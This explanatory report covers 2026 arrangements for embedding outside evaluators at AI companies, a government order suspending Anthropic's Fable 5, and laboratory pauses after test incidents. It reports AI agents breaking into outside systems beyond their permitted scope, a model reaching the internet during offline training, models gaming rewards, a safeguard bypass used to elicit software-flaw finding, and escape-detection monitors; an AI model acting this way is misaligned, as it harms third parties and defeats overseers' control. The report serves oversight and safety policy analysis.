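Companies have three main reasons for restricting outside researchers' access. A rival trying to imitate a model could learn more from its activations than from its answers alone. An outsider with fine-tuning access could remove the model's refusals and misuse it. Evaluators also learn things that competitors would like to know. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

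Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of its credit with AI companies. In May, attackers searched its public systems for weaknesses and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. But a small non-profit that held several companies' model weights or training records would be an attractive target.

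This is a good reason not to send such material to evaluators, but a weaker reason to stop them from seeing it. They can examine it on the company's machines, much as medical researchers analyse patient records in a secure environment. They would then depend on the company for permission to publish their results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise and spoke of "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. They had often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, but a model can cause harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company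 Hugging Face during internal testing in July, and Apollo says a check of the final version could not have caught this.

The companies soon disagreed with evaluators over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters' sources said the companies feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposed remedy was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

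Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun work under its most generous access terms. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. The middle tier gives them more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. The highest tier adds employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

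| Company and assessor | People and time | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people with office space and company hardware | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI approves which employees they may talk to and may withhold some information |
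| OpenAI: METR | Not stated | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks on site | OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Only approved models, documents and researchers |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Not stated | The internals of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

The agreements give evaluators much more time than they had before. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI in total. That is at most 18 person-days, compared with about 500 for six people working full-time for four months. The three had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete.

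Even with more time, OpenAI's outside assessors lack the access that employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that it expected to expand the arrangements, and that assessors could ask to speak to other staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's promise.

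Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to talk.

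Confidentiality can deprive readers of important evidence, as the first report under Anthropic's new terms shows. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives METR's main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say this and to describe which conclusions depended on the missing material.

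That is better than an unexplained gap, but outside researchers still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes its summary harder to rely on than if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction.

University researchers have gained little from these arrangements so far, and none of the assessors in the table is a university. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) proposed special access for academics because they have the expertise and independence to examine company models, and noted that OPT-175B, released in 2022, had come with such a programme. Academics who want to study a model's internals can download an open-weight model, but they cannot be sure that their results apply to the more capable models that companies keep on their own servers.

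## The 2026 suspensions: a government order and the laboratories' own pauses

Filters and identity checks leave most of a service running, but on 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for everyone, three days after releasing it. It also switched off Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions. The US government had ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals. In July, OpenAI and then Anthropic discovered that their models had got into outside computer systems without permission during tests, and both companies stopped some of their research. OpenAI stopped more of its research in September.

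The order took a product away from its customers, while the companies' own pauses mainly held up their researchers.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the department |
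| 26 June | The department exempts some partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to a "foreign person" anywhere, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule also covered "deemed exports", which are transfers of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. It therefore applied to a French student in Boston and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

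The order took effect immediately. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

An online service may know where a customer connects from and how she pays, but neither shows her citizenship. A passport check would also have burdened the Americans whom the order did not restrict. Anthropic spoke of "hundreds of millions of people" with access to the model. If 100 million of them had each spent five minutes proving their nationality, the checks would have taken about 8.3 million hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed their own controls on users' nationality. A business that had built Fable into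 its own software would have had the same difficulty as Anthropic in verifying its users' nationality.

Mythos 5 could return first because few organisations used it and Anthropic knew who they were. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Partners abroad waited longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about them when the controls ended on 30 June.

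The exemption of 26 June also covered foreign employees of the trusted partners and of Anthropic. But it did not mention Fable 5, according to Mondaq's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). For four days, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could therefore lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5, which had more. Anthropic's accounts do not state how many employees lost access or which projects they had to put aside.

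On the same day, according to Mondaq, another AI developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Most customers also had to wait, but nobody lost access to a model they already relied on.

### The government's reasons

Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed one of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic says it tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same flaws. It concluded that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos-class models.

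The company had a lot to gain from that conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to check, and Amazon took part in the review. A more important limitation is that the tests compared other models only with what the researchers had obtained from Fable, and the technique may have been capable of obtaining more. If it had also worked on harder tasks, where Fable is much better than other models, the weaker models' success on easy tasks would have been little reassurance. Anthropic responds that the technique only allowed routine defensive work, of a kind that its filters block as a precaution.

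Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter: he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Two days after the order, a senior official gave a third reason, saying that Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

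A ban on foreign nationals fits none of these reasons well. An American criminal could exploit a faulty safeguard as easily as a foreign criminal could. The ban makes more sense against foreign intelligence services, but their officers can use false identities, and the ban also shut out hospitals and banks in allied countries. If the reason was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic, the nationality of its customers was irrelevant.

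A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. This history is a reason to be suspicious of the government's motives, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the bypass is.

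The legal basis was also uncertain. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. Others pointed out that export rules do not control remote access to a hosted model. Facing an immediate threat of penalties, Anthropic could hardly leave the models running while lawyers settled the question.

### The security experts' letter and the encryption controls

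More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter urging the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the suspension could slow down the people who find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives the example of Mozilla, which used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and then fixed them.

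That example supports restoring Mythos 5 much more than restoring Fable 5. Fable's filters already sent most security work to Opus 4.8, which stayed available during the suspension. A defender without access to Mythos therefore lost little help with security when Fable was suspended, while a lawyer or an economist lost all the help that only Fable could give. Weekly counts of the flaws that Project Glasswing's members verified before, during and after the two weeks without Mythos 5 would test the executives' argument fairly directly.

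Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thought the shutdown might have been what officials wanted. He told Stokel-Walker that "their real goal was to block use by everyone", Americans included. A Politico report that Bove cites gives this some support, because it describes earlier requests that Anthropic withdraw Fable voluntarily. Alternatively, officials may not have known that the company couldn't check nationality.

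Swire compared the order with American controls on encryption in the early 1990s. The government treated encryption products as munitions and tightly restricted their export, so companies had to separate what people could use at home from what they could share abroad. The Clinton administration relaxed many of these rules later in the decade. Swire sees a similar danger now, arguing that if allies' banks and power companies can't use the best defensive tools, American security suffers as well as their own.

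The comparison is less helpful on enforcement. A copy of an encryption program kept working once someone had taken it abroad, whatever the law required, whereas a hosted model stops working everywhere as soon as the company turns it off. The 2026 control was therefore much easier to enforce than the earlier ones, but it was also more disruptive, because it interrupted work already under way and affected American users as much as foreign ones.

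### The filter that came with Fable's return

*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing the national security concerns. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier stops the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate.

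Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. The new filter therefore does little to keep people from getting those results, unless Opus's own safeguards block the request. The filter is useful only if the technique might have unlocked more dangerous abilities, a possibility Anthropic dismisses. If Anthropic is right, the filter inconveniences programmers mainly to reassure the government.

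The July filter probably disrupted most users less than the suspension did. For 19 days, customers who wanted Fable had to send every request to another model. If the new filter diverted an extra 1% of a user's requests, it would take 1,900 days, or more than five years, to divert as many. For a programmer who lost an extra 20%, it would take 95 days. Fable 5.1, which interrupted users less often, replaced the model after about two months, so the July filter would have had to divert about 31% of the programmer's requests to match the suspension. This comparison counts only diverted requests, not the time spent rewording them or the trouble that one block can cause in a long automated task.

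In further concessions, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power. If that testing delays a release, customers will wait longer for the new model but will probably face less risk of suddenly losing it.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. The draft scale rates a technique by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the June technique would score low on the first two. An agreed scale might have let officials demand a repair without a shutdown. But the companies drafting it all have an interest in keeping models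 on sale, so the government would need to check their scores.

### Anthropic's own pauses

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what the company stopped.

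| Work on unreleased models | How long it stopped | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests by outside groups | Not stated | Running again under new rules |
| Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests | "Briefly" | Running again |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Mostly running again, with some tasks awaiting review or better monitoring |

Anthropic paused only the riskier tasks in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It used the time to move its most dangerous tests to better-isolated machines and to build classifiers to detect a model's attempts to escape its test environment. When a classifier detects an attempt during a test, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's researchers now work under the same kind of control as its customers, and a false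 alarm can end their experiments too.

Outside evaluators lost time during the pause and have had more work since. Anthropic asked every group that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate its test machines, check them before each evaluation, monitor the model continuously and stop any run that exceeds its permitted scope. These precautions are sensible but may be hard to fit into a short testing period. An evaluator who had five days with a model and spent two checking the test machines would lose 40% of her time, though she could avoid most of that loss by preparing before the model arrived.

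The largest movement of staff came in April, before the summer pauses, when Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer, before the company discovered the incidents. The 150 reassignments should therefore not be counted among the effects of the summer pauses.

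Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it had been producing tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, such as rewarding a model for cheating, and put them back only after repairs. The company suspects that such faults contributed to the later incidents. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. Its staff had grown used to false alarms, as Herley's web users had with browser warnings.

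### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI barred frontier models on its research clusters from any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

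OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations then continued under stricter controls. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and some smaller experimental runs were still paused on 1 September. The company moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems first. This order made sense because researchers needed to test the models to decide when the other work could restart.

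These pauses did not cover the products OpenAI already sold. Based on later tests, the company says the safeguards on those products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened inside its research systems. If so, suspending customers' access would have added little protection.

OpenAI warned customers that its monitoring of the next model, GPT-6 Astra, might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long automated tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or its coding app might be able to review a paused action and continue, but for developers using the API, the task would stop.

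### The wider pause in September

On 20 September, a model that was supposed to work offline during training reached the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*). Inference means running a model to get answers. OpenAI would restart this work only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. It also decided never to resume training the model that had reached the internet.

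AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) links the pause to incidents from the summer in which OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier, on 25 September, that it was reviewing those incidents. OpenAI's own report instead attributes the pause to the event of 20 September. According to the report, the safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet, so the same weakness might have undermined the protection around other models.

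OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, which it described as 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). That puts the start at 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. It decided on the wider pause later, so most of the affected work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

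Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other organisations use, so people outside the company also benefited (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). These discoveries help justify the breadth of the pause, because repairing only the original gap would have left the other weaknesses in place.

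### Harm, breadth and authority

| | Government order | Anthropic's summer pauses | OpenAI's summer pauses | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | A reported bypass, but no reported attack | Access to outside systems without permission | A break-in at another company | Internet access that OpenAI says it contained |
| What stopped | Two models, for all customers | Some tests and training | Most risky research, then the largest training run | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models |
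| Who decided | The Commerce Department, though Anthropic extended the cut-off to everyone | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who paid | Customers, foreign staff and Anthropic | Researchers and outside evaluators | Researchers and the company | Researchers and the company |
| Condition for restarting | Government approval | Better isolation and monitoring | Stricter security for each kind of work | A confirmed repair and further tests |

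The suspension that affected the most people was based on the weakest evidence of harm. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a government may have to act before an attack happens, and far more potential attackers can reach a model on sale to the public than one inside a laboratory. But Anthropic could have imposed a narrower suspension by sending every request about code to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new filter, and keeping Fable for everything else. Programmers would have lost as much as they did under the actual suspension, but historians and translators would have lost nothing. The order didn't allow this because it restricted access based on who the users were, regardless of what they asked for.

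The two companies had better reasons for their pauses. Their models had already reached systems they had no permission to enter, and the work they paused used the same kind of test environments or network controls. The companies could also pause one category of work and let others continue, because they knew what each group of researchers was doing.

A company that pauses its own work bears much of the resulting loss, so it has good reason not to stop more than necessary. It also has a reason to stop too little and restart too soon, especially if a competitor is still training. Anthropic and OpenAI each set their own conditions for restarting and judged for themselves whether they had met them. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several further vulnerabilities found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had repaired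 all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

A voluntary pause also can't begin until the company notices the problem. US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic on this point in a letter to the company (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). By Anthropic's account, the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, staff began the review that uncovered it. Anthropic had spent much of that spring improving its security but acknowledges that it largely overlooked evaluations.

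The government's order took effect within hours, but Lutnick did not tell Anthropic what specific repair would end it. The two sides worked that out over the next two and a half weeks, while customers waited. In September, OpenAI could at least tell its researchers what had to happen before they could start again.

### Measured and claimed losses

The dates are the firmest evidence of how much these stops disrupted work. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days and Mythos 5 for at least 14. One of OpenAI's two pauses lasted two weeks and the other at most 11 days, though some work stopped for longer. Anthropic also reports discarding three days of training in February after it noticed a model learning to game its rewards.

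Most other claims of loss lack figures. OpenAI says its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not say how many experiments it postponed or how late they finished. Anthropic's "hundreds of millions of people" refers to everyone who could have used Fable, so it is weak evidence of how many had begun to depend on it in three days. Bove notes that the threat of further orders could have hurt the company's plans to sell shares to the public, but that possible loss to investors is separate from the time users lost.

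If all 150 engineers in Anthropic's staff changes had spent ten weeks on security, they would have used 1,500 weeks of work, or about 30 years for one person. This estimate is rough because the ten weeks are a guess. The company got better security in return, but customers lost the new features those engineers would otherwise have built, and nobody has counted these.

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, though the share varies a good deal. If its supply of computers is fixed, the company can run about 17% less of that activity. Over 12 weeks, that would equal the activity lost in a complete two-week stop. The effect on research should be smaller, because the monitoring doesn't cover all of OpenAI's computing. But the monitoring continues after the pause has ended, so within a few months it could easily displace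 more research than the pause did.
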